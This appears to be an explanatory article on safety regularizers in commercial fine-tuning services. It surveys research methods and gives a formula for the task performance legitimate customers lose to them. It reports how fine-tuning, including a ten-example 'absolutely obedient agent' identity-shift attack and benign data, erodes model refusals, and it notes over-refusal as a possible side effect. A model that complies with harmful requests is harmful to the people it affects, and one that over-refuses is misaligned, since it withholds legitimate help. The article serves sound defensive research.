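# What safety regularizers cost legitimate customers of fine-tuning services, and how to measure it

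## How fine-tuning services work and why they constrain customers

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a fairly small set of examples so that it does a particular job better. A fine-tuning service sells this to other organisations. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains a customized copy of its model and usually hosts it. By January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customization or had announced plans to, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).

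Fine-tuning services offer models that have already been trained to refuse harmful requests. Customization can undo part of that safety training, so providers add safeguards. One kind, the safety regularizer, changes the training run itself by adding a penalty, constraint or projection that keeps the model close to its earlier safe behaviour while it learns from the customer's data. This may also stop the model from fully learning the customer's task, leaving a law-abiding customer with a worse model than the same data could have produced. How much worse the model is, and how to measure the difference, are open questions.

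### From a file of tickets to a working model

A firm whose staff sort every incoming support ticket between billing, shipping and technical support may want a model to do the sorting. The starting model, which is the safety-trained model the provider offers before any training on customer data, can already do this to some degree if a prompt describes the departments. But the firm has its own habits about which tickets go where, and its archive holds thousands of past decisions, too many to fit in a prompt.

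So the firm builds a file. Each line is one example, written as a short conversation in which the text of a ticket is followed by the answer the model should give, here the name of a department. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good ones. The firm keeps some tickets back for testing, uploads the rest, picks a starting model and launches a training job. When the job finishes, the firm's software can call the new model by its identifier, through the same interface as before. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, stay with the provider. The firm then runs the starting model and the new one on the tickets it kept back. If the provider has trained in the standard way, the difference between the two scores is the tuning gain, which is what the firm is paying for.

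The standard way is supervised fine-tuning. For each ticket, the training program computes the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, then adjusts the weights to raise it. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | ticket) over the file. This sum contains no safety term. Training on it alone is ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline for any claim about what customers lose when a safeguard is added.

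Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA trains a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Microsoft uses LoRA for its customers' models, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lets customers choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning, according to its *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*.

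The provider did the safety training before the firm became a customer. Part of that training can also be supervised fine-tuning, on harmful questions paired with refusals. Another part is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Both methods change the same weights the model uses for everything else, and later training can change those weights again.

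### Why providers intervene

The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023), which used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. The job cost less than $0.20. It raised the share of 330 test requests that received answers of the most harmful grade, as judged by GPT-4, from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI already screened training files at the time, but a file of a hundred harmful examples still got through. Another file of ten examples contained nothing overtly harmful, only conversations in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent", and it raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%.

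Those are attacks, and the ticket-sorting firm is not an attacker. Researchers describe the difference with the harmful fraction, p, the share of harmful examples in the training data; for a legitimate customer p = 0. Qi and colleagues tested that case as well. One pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, a similar collection, took it from 4.5% to 23.9%. (The starting figures differ because the system prompts did.)

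The effect also occurs in chat models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 customized versions of eight such models, all on harmless data. They counted refusals as weakened when the share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on Alpaca with LoRA weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Full fine-tuning, which they tried on two of the models, weakened refusals more than LoRA did. One of the two, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 53.5% to 84.4% after full fine-tuning.

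Longer training on more data seems to weaken safety further. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with LoRA on 10,000 examples for three passes, where Cao and colleagues had used 1,600 examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, rose from 11% to 61.75% after training on Alpaca and to 80.5% after training on Dolly. The two teams used different test requests and judges, so comparing their results gives only a rough estimate of the effect of scale. Similarly, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety can collapse after 100 harmless examples, and that LoRA softens the early collapse but protects less as the training grows.

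Fine-tuning on harmless data does not seem to make a model forget which requests are harmful, even when it makes the model more willing to comply with them. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They fitted each probe on the starting model, froze it and applied it to the customized versions. At the end of the request, the frozen probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the starting model, even in a customized model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. The change appeared a few tokens later, where the model is about to begin its answer. Zhang and colleagues used a different method and reached much the same conclusion, that harmless examples make the model more compliant in general but leave the distinction intact. This helps explain why a safeguard during training might work, since the model still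 has that distinction to preserve.

For the ticket-sorting firm, the evidence is more reassuring than the headline figures. Alpaca and Dolly consist of open-ended instructions, but Cao and colleagues also trained on maths word problems and medical exam questions, which have definite answers. Compliance with harmful requests then mostly stayed within a few points of the starting model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), uses the task closest to ticket sorting as its example, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Training on those labels alone hardly changed how harmful the model's answers were. If the firm later trains a model to write replies to tickets, its data will be closer to the riskier kind. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers erode refusals the most.

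A provider could in principle exempt the sorters and restrain the writers, but that division doesn't reliably predict which jobs will weaken a model. The maths problems weakened one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. The result can also depend on chance. Cao and colleagues ran each of 40 combinations of model and dataset with three random seeds, and in 4 of them the results fell on both sides of the ten-point threshold. The provider also doesn't know p in advance.

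Harmful answers put the provider at risk because the customized model runs on its servers and responds through its interface. Huang and colleagues describe a customer who deliberately corrupts a model, prompts it for harmful answers and leaves the provider facing the legal consequences, though they think careless customers are more common. Customers are also at risk, as in Qi and colleagues' example of a tutoring chatbot for high school students, whose operator trusts the starting model's safety training and never checks whether it survived fine-tuning.

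### Four places to act

Before any customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can make its safety training harder to undo. Huang and colleagues discuss one such method, Vaccine, which prepares the model so that later training changes its internal representations less. Every customer then starts from the same prepared model. This may well affect how the model learns, but the customer's own run uses the standard loss, so Vaccine does not count as a safety regularizer.

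Once the file arrives, the provider can screen it before training and either reject it or remove some of the examples. Screening for openly harmful text does nothing about harmless data that weakens the model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues built a filter for that problem, which ranks harmless examples by how far they push the model towards compliance, and removed the top 20%. The Llama model's attack success rate was then 32.5% on Alpaca and 47% on Dolly, well below the unfiltered results but still three to four times the starting level. The customer is worse off for losing a fifth of its legitimate data, though the loss function is again unchanged.

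Safety regularizers act during training. The provider can penalise the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, forbid certain changes to the weights, or remove the part of each update that would damage safety. Mixing refusal examples into the customer's data is nearly equivalent, because it adds a term to the loss that grows when the model stops refusing. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the starting model's 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better. They named regularized fine-tuning as another option but did not study its effect on customers' tasks. LoRA also limits what training can change, which preserves some safety. However, providers use it to save money, and a LoRA run with the standard loss is still ordinary fine-tuning.

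The last opportunity comes when the model is finished. A release check is a safety test that the model must pass before the customer can use it, and it does not change the weights. A provider could also repeat the safety training after every job, but Huang and colleagues explain that providers do not usually consider this because it takes too much computation and may reduce the performance that the customer paid for. Such repairs can harm a customer as much as a regularizer does, even though they come after the training and so fall outside the definition.

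Huang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, judge these defences by two conditions. Resistance means the model's harmfulness stays low after enough training on the customer's data. Stability means the model does the customer's task as well, or nearly as well, as it would have without the defence. A regularizer that froze the model completely would have perfect resistance, but the model could not learn the customer's task, so no one would buy the service. Stability is the condition that matters to a legitimate customer. The capability cost is the shortfall in stability, calculated as the score after ordinary fine-tuning minus the score after regularized fine-tuning.

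The two conditions also differ in whether the customer would notice a failure. In the survey's experiments, mixing harmful data into the training file barely changed accuracy on the customer's task. A firm that checks only its ticket-sorting score would therefore miss a loss of safety, but it would see any loss of capability in that score.

### What providers have disclosed

OpenAI and Microsoft, whose fine-tuning services are the two best documented, describe safeguards applied before and after training. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, from 2023, describes screening the training data with a moderation tool and a GPT-4-based system to preserve the model's safety features. OpenAI's guide, which now also includes a notice that the company is winding the service down, adds a check across 13 categories of harm before the model is released. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation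 for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page from the GPT-4o generation, describes checks on both the data and the finished model, with thresholds that customers cannot change. None of these documents mentions a safety penalty, a constraint on the weights, or refusal examples added to the customer's file. This is only weak evidence that providers don't use them, because a provider could add any of them without disclosing it, and a customer who receives only the finished model has no ordinary run to compare it with.

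AWS comes closer to describing a change in the training. *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes a service that lets customers blend their own data with datasets that Amazon has curated. AWS says this blending helps to preserve general skills and "safety benefits". It is optional, and the customer decides the proportions. The technical documentation, *Nova Data Mixing*, names categories such as code, maths, chat and reasoning, but the list is open-ended, so it is unclear whether the blend contains refusal examples.

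AWS has also published a test of the blending on a job much like the ticket-sorting one. *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* reports on a model trained on 14,511 examples to sort customer comments into 1,420 categories. AWS scored the model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model assigns wrong labels or misses right ones.

| Training data | F1 on customer comments | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
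|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Customer data only | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 75% customer data, 25% Amazon data | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The blend lost about 5 of the 17 points that customer data alone had gained, but it kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge. A firm that also wants the model to draft documents might accept that trade, while a firm that only sorts comments loses accuracy to preserve abilities it will never use.

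This is the closest thing to a production figure in the three companies' documents, and it measures what a customer loses when general ability is protected. AWS did not report how often any of the three models refused harmful requests. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS do not report in these documents what a paying customer loses to a safety regularizer, so outsiders have to estimate it from experiments on models they can train themselves.

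## How safety regularizers limit what a model can learn

In its simplest form, a safety regularizer adds a second term to the loss that ordinary fine-tuning minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety penalty

The penalty starts small and grows as training moves the model's behaviour away from that of the starting model. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts relative to the fine-tuning loss. At λ = 0 the run is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a very large λ the model hardly changes.

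### A penalty worked through on two tokens

Many regularizers measure the change with KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. If the starting model gives token v the probability p(v) and the customized model gives it q(v), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)),

summed over all tokens. The result is zero when the two models agree and rises as they diverge.

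Suppose a support ticket reports a double charge, and only two tokens can open the answer. The starting model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Billing" a probability of 0.1, but the correct answer in the firm's file is "Billing". If training brings the model to 0.5 for each token, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training reverses the two probabilities, the divergence is about 1.76.

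Let b be the model's current probability of "Billing". At each training step, the task loss raises the model's score for "Billing" in proportion to 1 − b, while the penalty lowers it in proportion to λ(b − 0.1). At the first step b is still 0.1, so the penalty has no effect. With λ = 1, when b reaches 0.5 the increase is proportional to 0.5 and the decrease to 0.4, so the score rises a fifth as fast as it would without the penalty. The two cancel at b = (1 + 0.1λ)/(1 + λ), and further training does not raise b beyond that value.

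| λ | Highest probability of "Billing" that training can reach | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Billing |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | Billing |
| 1 | 0.55 | Billing |
| 3 | 0.33 | Sure |
| 10 | 0.18 | Sure |

A firm that always takes the more likely answer loses no accuracy until λ passes 1.25, when the answer becomes wrong. Across a whole archive of tickets, errors would appear more gradually as λ rises, starting with the labels to which the starting model gave the lowest probability. This example is simplified, because a real model uses the same parameters for all tickets and tokens, but it shows why a regularizer can appear not to affect accuracy at one value of λ and then greatly reduce it at a slightly larger one.

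Bach and Tran (2026) tested one of the simplest regularizers of this form in *Guardrails in Logit Space*. It penalises, at every position, the squared change in the model's raw score for a word that is common in refusals, such as "I" or "cannot". As the penalty's weight, λ, rose, learning got slightly worse and safety improved greatly. Loss on held-out examples, which falls as a model learns its data better, was 0.79 with ordinary LoRA, 0.80 at λ = 1 and 0.81 at λ = 2. The attack success rate fell from 16.7% to about 3% at λ = 1, and to 0.6% or 1.9% at λ = 2, depending on the word.

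Bach and Tran chose λ to suit each dataset, with larger values for risky data and 0.1 for commonsense reasoning. A provider that doesn't know the harmful fraction p can't do that reliably. It would probably set one λ for everyone, so legitimate customers would train under a value chosen with attackers in mind.

### Constraints on the words of the answer

Safety training seems to change mainly how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first few tokens most, and six training steps raised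 the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Their regularizer, Constrained SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), therefore protects the opening. It replaces the ordinary loss for the token at position t with

−(2/β) × ln σ(β × ln r),

where r is the customized model's probability for the correct token divided by the starting model's, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength β depends on the position: 0.5 for the first token, 2 for tokens 2 to 5, and 0.1 from then on. When β is small, this is almost the ordinary loss. When β is large, the loss has almost nothing left to gain once the token is as likely as it was in the starting model.

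The effect on learning is easiest to see in the gradient, the signal that tells the training program how to adjust the weights. Constrained SFT multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by 2/(1 + r^β):

| How much likelier the correct token has become (r) | First token | Tokens 2 to 5 | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 9 times | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
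| 100 times | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

The regularizer limits the ratio of a token's probability under the fine-tuned model to its probability under the starting model. A token that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 keeps a good part of its gradient, even at positions 2 to 5, because its probability has less than doubled. At those same positions, a token that goes from 0.001 to 0.1 has almost no gradient left, because its probability has grown a hundredfold, though it is still unlikely. This arithmetic suggests that the regularizer most obstructs customers whose answers must begin in a way the starting model would almost never produce, such as with a fixed code, in an unusual file format or in another language.

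Harmless tasks often need this kind of change. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that training on two ordinary tasks, summarising chats and writing database queries, also produced the largest gradients at the opening tokens. The starting model is likely to begin with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the customer's examples go straight to the answer. For the ticket-sorting firm, the whole answer may fit within the five constrained tokens. In the closest test of that case, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained a model on harmless data to label news articles by topic, and Constrained SFT lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. But topic names are common words, and a firm with labels like "Q7-B" could lose more accuracy.

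Applying the strong constraint to the whole answer does far more damage. When Qi, Panda and colleagues set β to 2 at every position, accuracy on maths word problems fell to 2.1%, below the starting model's 25.5%.

Constrained SFT also begins with ten warm-up steps at a reduced learning rate, because its gradient is at first identical to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and a few large steps could undo the safety training before the constraint takes effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmless chat summaries raised the attack success rate to 23.4%. Adding only the warm-up held it to 3.8%, close to the full method's 3.2%, with no loss in task performance. The warm-up alone did nothing against harmful examples, but a provider worried only about legitimate customers might still get much of the protection without a regularizer, at least on tasks like this one.

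Wang and colleagues constrain particular tokens instead of positions. Their method, PACT, first measures how much more likely safety training made each token in response to harmful requests, and keeps the top 50. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, these include "I", "cannot", "provide", "or" and the comma. As a check, the researchers raised the scores of those 50 tokens while the untuned base model was answering, which cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect.

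During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty, with λ = 3, that covers only those tokens. At each position it takes the starting model's probabilities for the 50 tokens, multiplies each by the token's safety ranking score d(v), and rescales them to sum to one:

target(v) = p(v) × d(v) / Σ p(u) × d(u), with the sum running over the 50 tokens u.

The penalty measures how far the customized model's probabilities for the same tokens are from this target. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary preserved too little safety when weak and kept the model from learning the customer's task when strong. Their own penalty also began to interfere with learning once λ passed 5.

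PACT has a further step to deal with harmful training data. If a customer's example contains a harmful answer, the first half of that answer makes the starting model less likely to refuse, and therefore a less reliable reference. PACT therefore runs the starting model a second time without the prompt and mixes the two sets of scores. In tests with 10% harmful data, this step contributed most of the added safety, lowering attack success on one benchmark from 51.5% to 10.5%. The mixing also applies to legitimate customers, whose data contains no harmful answers. Wang and colleagues intend the no-prompt scores to have little weight on harmless data, but under their formula that weight cannot fall below about 29% at the start of an answer.

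PACT should hardly affect a model that sorts tickets if its labels contain none of the 50 tokens. It would probably obstruct a customer that needs to use those tokens differently, such as a firm that trains a model to write replies and wants to replace "I can provide" with its own house style. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ten highest-ranked tokens include the marker that ends an answer, so the penalty might also affect how readily a model learns to write shorter or longer answers. The PACT paper doesn't test either effect.

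It is also unclear how much the choice of tokens matters during training. Bach and Tran found that penalising changes to randomly chosen tokens also made models safer. If that holds more widely, a provider could penalise changes to tokens that the customer's task seldom uses, which might protect safety while interfering less with what the model learns for that task.

### Constraints on the weights

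Other regularizers restrict the weights themselves, whatever words they produce. The plainest version is a proximal term, which penalises the squared distance between the current weights w and an earlier set w₀:

total loss = task loss + (ρ/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

Lisa combines this proximal term with safety training. It alternates between training on the customer's data and training on refusals, and in each phase the term keeps the model near the weights it had when that phase began. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested Lisa with ρ set to 1 and 100 safety steps for every 900 task steps.

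A proximal term applies the same penalty to every weight, but it limits some learning more than other learning. Suppose the task loss is quadratic in a weight near its minimum, with curvature a. The weight then settles a fraction a/(a + ρ) of the way from w₀ to that minimum. With ρ = 1, a weight that matters a lot to the task (a = 9) makes 90% of the move, and one that matters only slightly (a = 0.1) makes 9%. We infer from this formula that a customer with one strong, simple pattern to teach should lose little learning in each stretch, while a customer whose task depends on many small adjustments, such as a specialist vocabulary or a less common language, should lose more. Because w₀ moves forward with each stretch, a longer run could recover some of the lost learning.

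Safe LoRA looks at the direction of the change and ignores its size. The provider subtracts the weights of the base model, from before safety training, from those of the safety-trained model. The difference V marks the directions in which that training moved the model. Safe LoRA then replaces the LoRA update ΔW in selected layers with its projection onto those directions:

ΔW → C × ΔW, where C is the matrix that projects onto the directions in V.

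If a layer had only two weights, and V pointed along the first, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0). Kim and colleagues applied the projection to layers where the original and projected updates differed by more than a set threshold. Safe LoRA does this after ordinary LoRA training has finished, so it is strictly a repair rather than a regularizer. It affects the customer much as a regularizer would, except that the model cannot relearn in another way what the projection removed.

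AsFT uses the same difference between weights but applies it during training. It penalises the part of the update outside the alignment direction by adding a term of roughly λ × ‖(I − C)ΔW‖², where I − C selects the part the projection would discard. In the two-weight example, AsFT would penalise the 4 without deleting it, so training could keep part of it if that lowered the loss on the customer's data enough to offset the penalty, or could find a solution that relies more on the first weight.

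Another inference is that both methods should obstruct customers whose tasks need changes of a kind that the original chat and safety training never made. Teaching a model to hold a politer conversation probably overlaps with V a good deal. Teaching it the part numbers in a warehouse probably doesn't, so the methods would probably obstruct that task even though it has nothing to do with safety.

*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid restraining such harmless changes by estimating which changes would make the model less safe and damping only those. The model answers 50 harmful prompts, and a second model scores the answers for safety. The method then calculates the gradient of that score, which shows how each of the first model's weights affects it. From this gradient it extracts the 32 directions in each weight matrix that affect safety most. Each direction i has an importance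 wᵢ, scaled so that the squares of the 32 importances add up to one.

ASCENT then splits the customer's update into its parts along those directions. If part cᵢ is positive, the update is estimated to improve safety in that direction, and ASCENT leaves it alone. If cᵢ is negative, ASCENT shrinks it to cᵢ/(1 + λwᵢ²). The paper sets λ = 1, so a part of −2 in a direction with importance wᵢ = 0.5 becomes −1.6. ASCENT doesn't change anything outside the 32 directions.

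The damping is light. At λ = 1 it can remove at most half of the task update along any one direction, and if all 32 directions were equally important it would remove about 3% along each. A separate correction changes the model more. Every 16 training steps, ASCENT re-estimates the directions and moves the weights a small fixed distance towards greater safety, regardless of the customer's data. On its own, this correction lowered task scores. Qi, Wang and colleagues report that adding the damping brought scores back to at least the level of ordinary fine-tuning. One would not expect this from the formula alone, because damping only reduces the task update.

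ASCENT is probably riskiest for customers whose legitimate work resembles what the judge marks as unsafe, such as a security company that describes attacks or a publisher of crime fiction. Their updates would have negative parts more often, and the regular push towards safety could also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

### Freezing part of the model

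Enough pressure from the customer's data can outweigh a penalty, but training can't change weights that are frozen. Choosing which weights to freeze is difficult because the effects of safety training aren't confined to a small set of individual weights. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, the average success rate across four kinds of attack was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with the most safety-relevant 10% of weights frozen, and 18.4% with half of the weights frozen.

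Their method, WSR-Tune, first changes the coordinates in which it describes the weights. It works in four steps:

1. Run the starting model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and record the inputs H that reach each layer.
2. Find the main directions U in which those inputs vary, by decomposing HHᵀ into UΣUᵀ, and rewrite the layer's weights W as WU. The model computes the same thing as before, but each number now describes a direction and no longer a single connection.
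3. Measure how strongly the loss on refusals responds to each of the new numbers.
4. Freeze the 10% with the strongest response and train the rest on the customer's data.

Freezing 10% of the parameters in the new coordinates reduced attack success to 14.7% and leaves the other 90% for the customer to train. Attack success was higher when half of the original weights were frozen.

Kim and colleagues also measured how far the frozen part overlaps with a customer's task, which the other papers here do not. They calculated what share of the strength of each layer's inputs lies along the frozen directions. The share was 53% for safety examples and 36% for maths word problems, compared with 32% and 29% when freezing in the original coordinates. The new coordinates therefore separate safety from maths better, but more than a third of the maths signal still passes through weights that training cannot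 adjust. The overlap would presumably be larger for customers whose inputs resemble the safety data, such as a company that trains a model to moderate abusive messages.

The overlap may matter more under LoRA, which has few trainable numbers to begin with. Kim and colleagues' LoRA version freezes 30% of them.

### Time, memory and safety data

Any method that compares the customized model with the starting model has to run both. Bach and Tran measured 581 milliseconds per training step against 435 for ordinary LoRA, or 1.34 times as long. Wang and colleagues timed two methods on the same job, training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to label news articles:

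| Method | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,071 s | 18.7 GB |
| Constrained SFT | 1,590 s | 21.9 GB |
| PACT | 1,711 s | 34.0 GB |

Constrained SFT took 1.48 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. PACT, which runs the starting model twice, took 1.60 times as long and used 1.82 times the memory. A provider could probably reduce the extra time for Constrained SFT by computing the reference probabilities once and reusing them in later passes through the data, because neither the starting model nor the customer's file changes.

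Lisa requires a set of refusals, and its schedule adds about 11% to the total number of steps if the customer's own training stays the same length. Safe LoRA and AsFT require the weights from before safety training, which a provider has but an outside researcher often doesn't. Safe LoRA adds only some matrix arithmetic at the end of training, while AsFT computes its penalty at every step.

ASCENT appears to need more computing resources. Each safety estimate requires generating answers to 50 harmful prompts, running an eight-billion-parameter judge model and computing a gradient for the full weight matrices. An 80-step run needs about five estimates. The paper does not report running times or memory use. ASCENT also merges its changes into the full weights, so each customer ends up with a complete model instead of a small LoRA file. A provider hosting thousands of customers would have to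 store thousands of complete models.

WSR-Tune does most of its extra work before training. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on one Nvidia B200 GPU, finding the new coordinates took 9 minutes 31 seconds and about 30 GB of memory. Three passes of full WSR-Tune training took 39 minutes and 96 GB. Kim and colleagues did not time ordinary full fine-tuning, so how much time the method adds during training is unknown. The coordinates depend only on the starting model and the safety data, so a provider could calculate them once and use them for every customer. The LoRA version took about a third of the time and a little over half the memory of full WSR-Tune.

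### Hardening before the customer arrives

Vaccine and Booster both make a model more resistant to harmful training before any customer uploads a file. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and adjusts the starting model so that such a step has less effect.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces BECON, which reshapes the loss that an attacker would try to reduce. Earlier work tried to raise that loss's condition number, the ratio between its steepest and shallowest curvature. A high ratio can slow training, because the steep directions force small steps while the shallow ones need large steps. In the classical bound, the squared distance to the best solution shrinks by at least 10% per step when the ratio is 10, and by at least 0.1% when it is 1,000. Nguyen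 and colleagues point out that this is only a guaranteed minimum, so an attacker may progress much faster. BECON therefore also flattens the loss around the starting model. It takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest, and penalises the reduction, which is roughly ρ times the size of the gradient. When the loss is flat enough, harmful examples produce only a small gradient for training to follow.

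Nguyen and colleagues report that hardened models largely keep their ability to learn harmless tasks. Any loss affects every customer, probably most of all those whose legitimate answers closely resemble the harmful examples used in the hardening. Hardening does not increase the time or memory each fine-tuning job needs.

If hardening has already made the starting model slower to learn, the capability cost cannot detect that loss, because the ordinary and regularized scores both fall and the difference between them may be zero. Measuring the loss would require an ordinary fine-tuning run from the model as it was before hardening, and customers of a closed service cannot obtain that model.

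## How to calculate the capability cost to a customer

The calculation needs three scores on the same test: S₀ for the starting model, S_ord for the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the customer's data, and S_reg for the model after regularized fine-tuning on the same data. Then

tuning gain = S_ord − S₀

capability cost = S_ord − S_reg

share of gain lost = (S_ord − S_reg) / (S_ord − S₀)

The capability cost has the same units as the test score, and it is negative if the regularized model scores higher. The share of gain lost is that cost divided by the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which is what the customer paid for. This share is unreliable when the gain is small. If ordinary fine-tuning adds only two points, a capability cost of one point, which may be noise, counts as half the gain.

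### A worked example from 2024

Qi, Panda and colleagues published all three scores in 2024, when they introduced Constrained SFT, the regularizer that mainly protects the first few tokens of an answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, both now long out of date, on three harmless datasets: GSM8K (maths word problems), Samsum (chats to summarise) and SQL Create Context (questions to turn into database queries). For GSM8K, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the other two datasets, it is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer.

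| Model and task | Starting model | Ordinary | Constrained | Tuning gain | Capability cost | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Llama-2, Samsum | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 26.2 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Llama-2, SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 84.2 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 34.8 | −0.3 | −1% |
| Gemma, Samsum | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 15.5 | −0.4 | −3% |
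| Gemma, SQL | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 5% |

On the maths problems, Llama-2 lost about 27% of its gain from fine-tuning and Gemma lost nothing, so the loss depends on the model as well as on the regularizer and the task. The SQL rows show why it helps to report both the points lost and the share of the gain lost. Each model lost 0.6 points, but Llama-2 had gained 84 points and Gemma only 11, so Gemma lost a much larger share of its gain.

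### Why the baseline is ordinary fine-tuning

Constrained fine-tuning on a customer's data raised Llama-2's maths accuracy from 25.5% to 37.4%, while unconstrained fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 41.7%. The constraint therefore lost the customer 4.3 points, but a customer who saw only the 11.9-point rise would probably be pleased. Qi, Panda and colleagues also compare with the starting model, correctly noting that both kinds of fine-tuning improve on it in all three tasks. Readers can't see the loss if a paper reports only this improvement.

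The ordinary run should also use the customer's whole file. If a provider drops some of the customer's examples to make room for refusals, that loss is part of the capability cost, and using the shortened file for the ordinary run would leave it out of the measurement.

Researchers who study safety training often speak of a "safety tax", which has a different baseline. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a method for making reasoning models safer, define it as

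safety tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)),

where J is the model's score on reasoning tasks, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. This formula measures what the provider's own safety training did to the model's general abilities, before any customer arrived. It also counts every improvement as zero tax. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score across five tests of maths, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4, so the tax was zero. But SAVeR² trains on maths, code and general questions alongside the safety data. Training on those alone might have raised the score further, and the formula could not detect the difference.

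Sun and colleagues also define a tax for a single training step, which is much closer to the capability cost. It compares a step that uses both safety and reasoning data with a step that uses only the reasoning data. To a first approximation, the difference is −η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is the inner product of the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. The safety data slows the learning of reasoning when the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, and has no effect on it at that step when they are at right angles. The capability cost is the same kind of comparison, made over a whole training run on the customer's task.

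### Giving both methods a fair run

The measurement should use p = 0, the legitimate customer's case, but many published tests include harmful examples in the training files. The main tests in *Safety Anchor* (2026) use files that are 10% harmful, and *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses files that are half harmful. Including harmful examples can change which method appears to preserve more capability. In Wang and colleagues' test of news labelling on the AG News dataset, AsFT scored 2.1 points higher than Safe LoRA at p = 0 but 2.0 points lower at p = 10%.

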